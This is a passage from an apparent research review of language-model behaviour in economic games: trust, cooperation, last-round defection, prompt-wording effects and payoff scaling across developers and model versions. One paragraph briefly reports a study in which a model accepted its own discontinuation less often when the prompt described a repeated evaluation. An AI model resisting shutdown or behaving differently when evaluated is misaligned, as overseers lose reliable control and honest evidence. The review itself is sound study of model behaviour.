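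In the six games with two options, the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 points after the further training. Although the base models' average fell slightly, those in five of the seven families cooperated more with the longer record. Most of the change appeared after training on example answers, and the additional drop of about 3 points after the further training was too small to distinguish from zero with seven families.

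One of those six games is a trust game with one investor and two responders, all choosing at the same time. The investor decides whether to invest, and each responder states whether it would return money if the investor did. If m is the multiplier, an investment gives each responder 5m points, and a responder that returns money sends back 5(1 + s), where a higher s is better for the investor. A responder that cooperates therefore returns a fixed share, (1 + s)/m, of what it received. The study's cooperation rate counts all three players equally, so two thirds of it measures trustworthiness and one third measures trust. The trust-game rewards in *The Memory Curse* depended on the investor alone. Neither those rewards nor this study's cooperation rate is comparable with a transfer in the standard game.

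The small effect in base models also calls for some caution. In the donation game with 40 visible rounds, base models gave between 53% and 54% of the time whether the cost of giving was low or high relative to its benefit, which is close to the 50% expected from picking one of the two labels at random. Versions trained on examples gave about 14% of the time, and those with further training about 10%. Post-training may have made these models less cooperative, but it may also have taught them to understand the game. Liu and colleagues point out that some base models react to the record of earlier rounds, including two whose cooperation fell by 6 to 8 points.

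Later training can partly reverse the decline. In the Nemotron-Cascade family, tested at seven training stages, a late round of training on following instructions raised cooperation whether the record was short or long. The longer record still reduced cooperation more than it had in the base model.

The post-trained models' choices fit incentives only loosely. The researchers also gave all versions the same invented records and told them either that this was the last round or that there was a 99% chance of another. Cooperation in the trust game was 74% when the models were told the round was final and 75% when they were told another was likely, although a selfish responder should return nothing in a final round. In the public goods game, the researchers compared the models' choices when real past records were shown and when they were hidden. A selfish player in a final round should contribute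 nothing in either case. On average, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 percentage points in models trained on examples and by 12 in those with further training, with wide differences between families. These small models often responded to how others had treated the group even when the response could no longer earn them anything.

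## The same prompt given to many models: differences between developers and versions

When two studies use different prompts and find different behaviour, either the prompts or the models could be responsible. Affonso's April 2026 study rules out differences in prompts by giving the same ones to 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, including the standard trust game and a ten-round version, and made 826,990 decisions.

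Each prompt contained the rules, a record of all earlier rounds, and a request for a choice. In two-option games, Affonso gave the options neutral names such as J and F, redrew the names for each game, and reordered them every round. The prompts included the number of rounds but no persona or goal.

The 16 cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and programmed partners, five times per pairing. The nine leading models played only programmed partners, once each per game.

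### Trust and cooperation by developer

Affonso's trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the two trust games with a gift-exchange game. In the gift-exchange game, an employer sets a wage and a worker then decides how hard to work. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano scored lowest, at 0.03, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 0.66. The table compares the average index with cooperation in ten other games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games.

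| Developer | Models tested | Trust index | Cooperation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 0.57 | 55.2% | 39.3–71.5% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.40 | 28.3% | 1.5–53.7% |
| Google | 6 | 0.44 | 32.2% | 8.3–56.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.41 | 33.8% | 31.0–36.6% |
| Meta | 1 | 0.59 | 19.9% | |
| Mistral | 1 | 0.50 | 37.5% | |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0.45 | 49.4% | |

Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.66 comes from an index that combines three games, so it isn't the share of its money that the model sent. Affonso's supplement breaks down cooperation by round, but doesn't do so for transfers or return shares. We therefore can't tell from the published figures how quickly an investor stopped trusting a bad responder, though we can at least estimate this from Li and colleagues' scores.

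GPT-5 Nano's near-zero score resembles the result for o1-mini, which did not invest, but only o1-mini was told to maximise profit. GPT-5 Nano's written reasoning uses the words "optimal" and "equilibrium" about three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6's. It may have applied the textbook solution, in which the investor sends nothing, even when the responder was programmed to return a fixed proportion.

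A model can also have a high trust index and still rarely cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a higher trust index than the average for any other developer, but it cooperated in only 20% of choices in the cooperation games. It cooperated slightly more often after a partner defected (22%) than after a partner cooperated (14%).

### Newer versions

Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This gap of 70 percentage points is very large, and it is a better measure of the difference than the 48-fold ratio Affonso reports. The ratio is so high mainly because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero. Without GPT-5 Nano, the ratio would have been 11.

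Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% at Google. The OpenAI comparison starts with a "mini" model and ends with a smaller "nano" one, so it mixes the effect of age with that of size. The pattern is less clear when the product lines are separated.

| Product line | Earliest version | Next version | Latest version tested |
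|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1: 53.7% | GPT-5.3: 23.0% | GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2% | | Gemini 3.1: 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5: 69.0% | | Claude 4.6: 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5: 70.4% | | Claude 4.6: 71.5% |

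The two developers' small models moved in opposite directions. But OpenAI's full-size models recovered most of their drop with GPT-5.4, and Google's Pro line became less cooperative. Only Anthropic's models barely changed, and the table covers just one update for them. Rows for small and full-size models aren't directly comparable because the full-size models never played other language models.

By the published rates, GPT-5 Mini defects about twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, in 94% of choices instead of 50%. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently", but 33 is GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate divided by GPT-5 Nano's. The upgrade would still matter a great deal to a company that relied on the older model to maintain good relations with suppliers.

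A developer's reputation for cooperation can also go out of date quickly. In 2025, researchers from King's College London and the University of Oxford ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with more than 30,000 decisions, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*. 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative, researchers say* reports that they found Gemini "strict and punitive" and OpenAI's models far more cooperative. Affonso's results for GPT-4o Mini and the older Gemini models match this pattern, but those for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash show the opposite. Knowing that a model comes from OpenAI predicts very little about its cooperation rate, which ranges from 1.5% to 53.7% across the company's models, although Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation.

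### What the last round can reveal

Two models can cooperate equally often for different reasons. One may value cooperation or fairness, while the other cooperates only so that its partner will keep cooperating. The second reason disappears in the last round of a game of known length, because the partner can no longer reward or punish the player. A selfish player that has been building a good reputation should therefore defect in that round, while one that values cooperation for its own sake may still cooperate.

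The table shows how often the leading models cooperated in the first, ninth and tenth rounds of Affonso's cooperation games.

| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
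| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about equally often in round nine. In round ten, the last, Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of its 72 games and Gemini 3 Pro in none of its 61. Affonso attributes the Claude models' behaviour to cooperation being a "terminal value" for them, an end in itself, and suggests that Anthropic's training instilled it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this account less well, since its cooperation nearly halved in the last round.

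Opus 4.6 behaved more consistently than its 57% cooperation rate in the last round suggests. Many of the programmed partners defected often, and Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated but only 5% of the time after a partner had defected. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's leading models cooperated in every round with a partner who always cooperated. Much of the 43% defection rate in the last round therefore probably comes from games in which the partner had just defected.

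### Cooperating without looking ahead

A program that plays tit for tat would also cooperate in round ten with a partner who cooperated in round nine, without valuing cooperation or knowing that the game is ending. Opus 4.6's choices come close to that rule, so last-round cooperation alone doesn't show whether a model noticed the game was ending and cooperated anyway or hadn't considered it.

Some models do seem to ignore the final round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game. They contributed more when the prompt described an open-ended game than when it described one with a known end, but they didn't cut their contributions in the last round, which the prompt explicitly identified. Teo concludes that the models recognise a general type of game and retrieve a way of playing it, without working backwards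 from the end.

It's less likely that the Claude models can't look ahead, because Affonso found much smaller differences between models in games that test strategic reasoning than in cooperation games. But a model that can reason backwards may still not do so when its partner is cooperative and the rounds have become repetitive. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could ask the model before its last choice how many rounds remain and what the partner can still do in response.

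A selfish model could also have a reason to cooperate in the last round if it believes its partner will make the same choice. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, so a player who expects the choices to match does better by cooperating. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when both partners' choices were similarly linked to theirs. But Affonso's prompt gives a model no reason to think its partner's choice is linked to its own.

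### A second test of the last round

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested last-round behaviour with a very different prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma presented as a choice between a green and a blue project. The prompt said whether the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation, and after each round the model saw a picture of the partner's face. The partner was a program that followed either a generous strategy or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while taking advantage of it.

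With generous partners, Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Each result covers 90 games, so this is a stronger test than Affonso's when the partner has been kind throughout. Claude's explanations also show some planning. After its partner defected early, Claude defected too and wrote that it would cooperate again in round 3 if the partner changed course. Planning one round ahead takes less foresight than recognising that no round follows round 20, and de Melo and colleagues caution that such explanations may be rationalisations.

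To check that the models understood the payoffs, they were also given a "harmony game", in which cooperating pays more whatever the partner does. All three cooperated every time. So GPT-5.2's last-round defections don't come from a general habit of defecting, and the models' choices in the dilemma weren't a fixed response to the green and blue labels.

Gemini 3 behaved differently in the two studies. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round. In this study, Gemini 3 always did so when its generous partner had a good reputation. When the partner's reputation was bad, Gemini 3 cooperated more if the partner's expressions suggested cooperative intentions. The studies may have used different versions of Gemini 3, but a description of the partner seems to have been enough to change what looked like a firm rule.

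### When no round is known to be last

All of Affonso's ten-round games had a known end. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the probability of another round. Its "Trust Game" is a prisoner's dilemma, since both players choose at the same time and neither hands over money. Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other loses 1. The prompt told the models to maximise their expected total payoff.

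If a partner answers the first defection by defecting forever, the comparison used for the trust game shows that cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when 2 / (1 − d) ≥ 3, where d is the chance of another round. This requires d to be at least 1/3. Yue and colleagues tested values from 0.70 to 0.95, all well above this threshold, so their experiment can show how models respond to longer games, but not whether they stop cooperating when defecting would earn more, as o4-mini did in the donation game.

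Most of the six models earned the most per round when d was about 0.925, which gives an average of 13 rounds. Longer games helped some models and hurt others, and the ranking changed noticeably. The expected length is only one number in the prompt, so a ranking that depends on it is an unreliable basis for describing a model's character.

In the main tournament, Qwen3-max came first with 1.867 points per round and DeepSeek-V3.2 came last with 1.648. Only Qwen3-max and GPT-5 Mini (1.836) beat both simple programs used for comparison.

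GPT-5 Mini's success is surprising because Affonso classifies it as an "unconditional defector". A player who always defected could average 1.836 points only if its partners cooperated in 61% of rounds, which is unlikely when many of them retaliate. GPT-5 Mini therefore probably cooperated most of the time in this tournament. It may follow textbook game theory in both studies, defecting from the start when the final round is known and cooperating when it isn't. If so, "unconditional" is the wrong word, because its defection depends on whether the final round is known, which Affonso never varied.

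### One trial per pairing

For the leading models, Affonso ran each combination of game and programmed partner only once. The pooled difference between 41 of 72 games and none of 61 is still far too large to be due to chance. But the models completed between 56 and 90 cooperation games each, so they didn't all face the same mix of games and partners, which could partly explain smaller differences between them. Results for a particular game or partner are even less reliable.

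Yue and colleagues print ten matches between Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Both players cooperated throughout five of them. The other five consisted mostly of defection, and these were exactly the matches that DeepSeek opened by defecting. Gemini opened every match by cooperating. Someone who saw only one match could have concluded that the pair was perfectly cooperative or mostly uncooperative. Affonso's programmed partners are mostly more predictable than DeepSeek, but the tested model's choices still varied because Affonso set the temperature to 1.

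### Does one prompt reveal a personality?

Affonso calls these patterns "strategic personalities" and attributes them to how developers train their models. Liu and colleagues' *COOPSHIFT* supports part of that claim by showing that training can change cooperation. With 40 past rounds visible, models trained on example answers cooperated less than their base versions in 66 of 68 payoff settings, averaged across seven model families. This doesn't show that Anthropic's method made Claude cooperative, and Affonso acknowledges that the study can't identify what caused the patterns it found.

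A personality should also persist when the prompt changes. Affonso planned to test different cover stories, goals and personas but didn't run those tests at scale. Affonso did shuffle the options, which was sensible because Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that swapping the order of two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Shuffling keeps option order from skewing the averages, but it can't show how a model would play if the game were about suppliers or flatmates.

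The other studies suggest that whether a behavior carries over to a different prompt depends on the model. Claude's last-round cooperation appeared under both Affonso's bare prompt and de Melo and colleagues' much more detailed one, so it is the most likely to be a stable tendency. Gemini 3's last-round defection did not carry over, and GPT-5 Mini's constant defection probably didn't either. The differences between developers were also smaller in de Melo and colleagues' game. Over all 20 rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4% and Gemini 3 52.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had cooperated 42.9% of the time in their earlier experiment, so the newer OpenAI model was more cooperative, the opposite of Affonso's main trend.

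### The newest models

No published trust game appears to include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, or their later updates. The closest study, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a task where a model could accept its own discontinuation in exchange for credits for another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up much less when the prompt described a repeated evaluation. The task has no investor and no return to wait for, so it doesn't measure whether these models would trust a responder. Results for older versions are a poor substitute for testing the newer ones, given how much GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differ in Affonso's games.

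## Rewording the game while the payoffs stay the same

We learn little about a model from its tendency to trust or cooperate if that tendency disappears when someone rewrites the prompt. Researchers can check for this by changing a game's story, labels or layout while keeping every payoff the same. If the same model then plays differently, by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause.

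Unlike a stated goal or a persona, a rewording doesn't tell the model how to play. A player who cared only about the payoffs would have no reason to react to it.

### One trust game in two wordings

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tested this with seven one-round games, including the trust game. Each game had a plain prompt and 40 rewordings, most of them written by ChatGPT. Four models played all seven games: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. DeepSeek-R1 played three. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

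The plain prompt describes a standard trust-game experiment. The model has, for example, $6,000. Any money it sends to an anonymous participant is tripled, and the participant may return as much or as little as they like.

In one rewording, the model runs a small company with a business partner, who proposes spending some of the $6,000 in the business account on a joint marketing campaign. As in the original game, the money the model sends to the partner triples, and the partner decides how much to return.

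In both versions, a $2,000 transfer costs the investor $2,000 and gives the partner $6,000, so if the model sends more to the business partner, the wording caused the difference. Dong and colleagues want to know whether a pattern found under some wordings holds under others, a property they call behavioural portability.

### Testing whether a rule carries over

They divide each prompt into two parts. The payoff-relevant content, x, is everything that affects how good each choice is according to the person judging the model. The presentation, z, is everything else. In the trust game, they take x to be the investor's money ($1,000 to $10,000) and the multiplier (two to four), and z to include the story and the names.

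If a model responds only to x, a rule that predicts its transfers from x under some wordings should work just as well under a new one. The test has four steps:

1. Run the game under many wordings, varying the money and the multiplier.
2. Pool the data from some of the wordings and fit a simple linear rule that predicts the transfer from x.
3. Take a wording outside that pool and fit a second rule to 70% of its data.
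4. Use both rules to predict the other 30%, and compare the results.

The comparison uses total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible outcomes. Here, each outcome is a pair consisting of a predicted transfer and the actual one.

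Suppose that under the new wording the model sends half its money in 60 of 100 test prompts and all of it in the other 40, where the multiplier is higher. The rule fitted to this wording predicts every transfer correctly, while the rule fitted to the other wordings predicts half every time.

| Predicted transfer, actual transfer | Rule from other wordings | Rule from this wording |
|---|---|---|
| Half, half | 60% | 60% |
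| Half, all | 40% | 0% |
| All, all | 0% | 40% |

The distance is (0 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4. This limits how much the choice of rule can matter, because the average of any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the prediction and the transfer will differ by at most 0.4. For example, the share of correct predictions falls from 100% to 60%, a difference of exactly 0.4.

### Losses in the trust game

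Dong and colleagues call this distance the portability loss. It averaged 0.525 in the trust game, the same as in the dictator game and higher than in the other five games. It was smallest, at 0.052, when the models chose between two lotteries.

The table gives approximate trust-game losses with and without an instruction to reason step by step. These figures follow from the changes and averages that Dong and colleagues report, assuming that all four models are weighted equally.

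| Model | Answer only | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and Gemma-3-12B (average) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| All four | 0.55 | 0.50 |

With reasoning, the larger Llama's behaviour carried over better from one wording to another, but the smaller one's carried over worse. The effect also varied by game. Reasoning cut the average loss by about 80% in games with a printed payoff table, but raised it by 21% in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing. When reasoning about the ultimatum game, the models often considered fairness, and what seems fair may depend on the story. In the trust game, their reasoning nearly always mentioned the amounts at stake, so they weren't simply overlooking the payoffs.

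DeepSeek-R1 did better, with losses of 0.049 for lotteries, 0.049 for payoff tables and 0.129 for a number-guessing contest. It beat all the other models in the contest and came close to the best of them in the other two games. But the other models also had their smallest losses in these three games. Dong and colleagues didn't test R1 on the trust game or any other game about sharing and cooperation, so its results don't show that a reasoning model's trust would stay stable when the game is reworded.

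### How large is a loss of 0.525?

Another measure from the same study is much less dramatic than this figure. In the trust game, the rule fitted to other wordings had a typical prediction error only about 3% larger than the rule fitted to the new wording. Either the wordings changed transfers only modestly, or transfers varied so much under a single wording that the extra error was small by comparison.

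The two measures disagree partly because the distance can treat small differences like large ones. Dong and colleagues sort the predicted transfers into up to 20 bins, and the distance depends only on whether two predictions fall into the same bin. The difference between $5,000 and $5,200 can therefore count as much as the difference between $5,000 and $10,000. Two rules fitted to different samples will also disagree slightly even if the wording has no effect. To know how much of the 0.525 is due to wording, we would need the same figure for two rules fitted to separate samples of one wording.

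The ranking of games by how much wording affects them is also less certain than it looks. Mismatched predictions can cancel out more easily with two possible choices, as in the lotteries, than with thousands of possible transfers, so the lotteries may seem less sensitive to wording than they are. When Dong and colleagues instead measured how much knowing the wording improved predictions, the largest improvement without reasoning was in the payoff-table games. The study is good evidence that wording affects these models, but weaker evidence that it affects trust more than other kinds of choice.

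### Must an aligned model ignore the wording?

Dong and colleagues also argue that a portability loss is evidence of misalignment. They call a model aligned if it always chooses what the person judging it considers best. If that person's judgement depends only on x, and each x has exactly one best way to choose, an aligned model must behave identically on any two prompts with the same x. The proof is sound, but both conditions are doubtful in the trust game.

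When transfers are tripled, an investor who wants as much money as possible should send everything if they expect more than one third of the tripled amount back, and nothing if they expect less. At exactly one third, every transfer has the same expected payoff, so a model can send different amounts under different wordings without lowering its expected payoff. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about behaviour fails when there are several best choices.

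A more serious problem is that the story contains information about the partner, which affects the expected return. A business partner who will still be around next month has more reason to return money than an anonymous stranger. If this raises the expected return share from 30% to 40%, the best transfer jumps from zero to everything. A model that changed its transfer in response would be making sensible use of the information in the prompt.

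Wording can also change which norms apply. Someone might be happy for an assistant to send nothing to a stranger in an experiment, yet want it to take a co-owner's proposal seriously, especially when the money is in the company's account. In the theory, any such difference that matters to the person judging the model belongs in x, but the experiment treats the whole story as z.

These objections apply less to some of the comparisons. Two of the rewordings that Dong and colleagues print involve a business partner, one in a marketing campaign and the other in opening a new branch. It is harder to see why a model should trust the partner more with one project than with the other.

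Dong and colleagues point out that a loss of zero wouldn't show that a model is aligned either. For example, the profit-maximising o1-mini in Li and colleagues' experiment never invested, and it would be perfectly portable if it kept sending nothing under every wording.

### Cover stories

Unlike portability losses, experiments with cover stories show which wordings raise cooperation and which lower it, though most use games other than the trust game. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) put GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in several two-player games with different stories. GPT-3.5 reacted strongly to the story, while GPT-4 gave more weight to the payoffs. These models are now mainly of historical interest.

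Engel, Großmann and Ockenfels (2025) found strong framing effects in prisoner's dilemmas between models. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) write in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* that these effects resembled those found in people. By contrast, some models cooperated and others free-rode in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, and this gap largely remained in a narrative version.

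*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent numbers. The study is a robustness audit, which repeats an experiment with small changes that shouldn't matter and checks whether the conclusion holds. Two copies of a model played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with 30 runs per condition. Both had the persona of a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff and looks for weaknesses in the opponent.

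One version of the game used moral language and described the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person. Another used the language of risk. Ye and colleagues also rewrote the persona, originally a prose paragraph, as a bullet list or a small table. The figures below are changes in cooperation, in percentage points, compared with the standard game description or the prose persona.

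| Model | Moral language | Risk language | Persona as bullet list | Persona as table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 | +4.7 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.2 | −6.7 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The moral story had a large effect only on GPT-5.2, and neither story produced a statistically significant change in Gemini. The risk version calls cooperation "safer" and defection "riskier", even though a cooperator can end a round with nothing and a defector always gets at least one point, so it isn't a neutral rewording.

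### The same persona in a different layout

For three of the four models, the layout of the persona mattered far more than the story. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of choices with the prose persona and 23% with the bullet list. The list layout itself seems to have reduced cooperation, at least for this model. Although the list turned the phrase "while staying competitive" into a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", the table contained that instruction too, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as often with the table as with the prose.

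The effect also depended on the partner. With four programmed partners, the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, much less than when the model played a copy of itself. When both players have the same prompt, one player's defection can set off the other's, so a small initial change can grow. The table barely affected games between copies but changed cooperation with programmed partners by 59 points on average, so a test using only self-play would have missed this effect.

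Some of these differences may come from how the experiment handled answers. If the program still couldn't read an answer after one retry, it counted the answer as a defection, so a layout that produced more unreadable answers would look less cooperative. GPT-5.2's cooperation can't have been above 81% under the standard description, because moral language raised it by 19 points. Yet the same prose persona produced 98% in the persona test. An unlisted difference between the two tests probably changed cooperation about as much as the moral story did.

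*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same team, argues that stronger claims need more thorough checks of this kind. Testing a few prompts and random seeds might be enough to explore an idea, but researchers should vary many more parts of the design before recommending a policy. This seems right, and few of the trust-game studies would meet the standard for policy recommendations.

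### Suggesting a number

A prompt can also influence play by suggesting an answer. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested seven models in two games, each played for one round in groups of four. In the first, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, which loses value as the group takes more. In the second, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens, and players lose their contributions unless the group contributes at least 60 in total.

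The researchers filled in a suggested number in advance and added one sentence explaining that the model could change it. They calculated the suggestion's pull, which is how much it raised the probability that the model would choose that exact number. If a model would take 26 tokens 2% of the time without the suggestion and 90% of the time with it, the pull is 0.88. The table gives the average pull for each sentence.

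| Sentence after the suggested number | Taking from the resource | Contributing to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, so select whatever number you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests it, but choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

All four sentences leave the model free to choose, but the one that stresses its own preference had the weakest effect in both games. Some models' responses varied greatly with the wording. When the suggestion was to take 26 tokens, an amount that no theory of the game recommends, Qwen3.5-9B followed it with probability 0.27 under the first sentence, 0.90 under the second and zero under the third.

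Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than the model, but their averages don't clearly support this. In the contribution game, changing the sentence moved the average pull by at most 0.28. The models differed much more. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B hardly reacted to any suggestion, while Llama 3.3 70B had a pull of 0.96 under the first sentence. The results do show that a single prompt can't establish how suggestible a model is. GPT-5.4, for instance, ignored suggestions about what to contribute but often followed those about what to take.

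The GPT models answered with reasoning switched off, and the suggested number might have influenced their answers less if they had reasoned first. Still, trust-game prompts that suggest a number deserve some suspicion, including Guan and colleagues' prompts, which contain sample answers.

### Smaller stakes and other languages

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number shouldn't affect a player who cares only about payoffs, because the stake drops out of the conditions for cooperation in both the repeated trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this by multiplying the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models played copies of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 10,000 games. Each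 player had a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish.

The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show the cooperative persona's cooperation rate minus the selfish persona's, in percentage points. "Tiny payoffs" are those at the two smallest scales, where no payoff is above 1.

| Model | Cooperation across scales | Persona effect, tiny payoffs | Persona effect, larger payoffs |
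|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. Three of the five models moved by more than 15 points, but the average across all five moved by only 15 because the models often responded in opposite directions.

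The negative persona effects are stranger. At tiny payoffs, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including differences in training and the way models represent small decimals, but say their data can't distinguish between them.

The results would also fit a simple misreading, in which the model treats penalties as rewards. The game is framed as a criminal interrogation, and the numbers are penalties, so lower is better. At the basic scale, both players get 6 if both choose option A and 2 if both choose option B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. Option A is therefore defection. If the numbers were rewards, option B would score higher whatever the partner did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players would do better if both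 chose A than if both chose B. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, with the two options swapped. A model that misread the numbers this way but followed its persona would choose A when cooperative and B when selfish, and the analysis would record its cooperative choices as defection and its selfish choices as cooperation.

The Chinese and Arabic prompts encourage the mistake because they label the numbers as penalties but instruct the model to maximise its reward. These prompts can't explain all of Qwen's average gap, which was at least 68 points, because two languages out of five could produce an average gap of at most 40. Han and colleagues warn that their checks confirm the scoring but don't show that the models understood the game.

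This flaw makes the differences between languages hard to interpret. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English. The language in which a model cooperated most varied from model to model. The results show that translating a prompt can change play, but they don't establish whether the language or the translation is the cause.

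### A partner who resembles the model

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each model in a one-round prisoner's dilemma how similar its decision-making was to its partner's, from 0% to 100%. Without this information, eight of the nine models defected almost every time, and the ninth, the much older GPT-4o, chose more or less at random.

Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further.

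The score doesn't change the payoffs, but it may still be a good reason to play differently. In this game, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the model with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one half. Whether a player should reason this way is disputed, because the model's choice doesn't cause its partner's. Many models reasoned along these lines and usually described cooperation as the best way to maximise their own points.

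A purer test of wording described partners by how different they were instead of how similar. For example, a model was told that its partner was 20% different rather than 80% similar, which should mean the same thing. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini played much as before, but Gemma 4 31B cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether.

Gemini and Claude also largely ignored where the score came from. They cooperated at high scores even when told that the score was based on random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how a partner will play. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma mostly discounted such scores. Each result rests on only ten answers, so small differences between levels of similarity don't mean much.

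### Where play held steady

Kundu and colleagues also multiplied the payoffs by 3 and by 10, and found no real change in how five of the models responded to similarity. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the scaling results in ten-round games, because Han and colleagues found the largest changes at tiny payoffs. Kundu and colleagues only made the payoffs larger, and their prompts used rewards, which are harder to misread than penalties.

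When Kundu and colleagues removed the numbers and gave only each player's ranking of the outcomes, the overall pattern stayed the same, although models cooperated less at intermediate levels of similarity. The models' reasoning shows that the pattern held because they usually replaced the ranking with the textbook payoffs and calculated as before.

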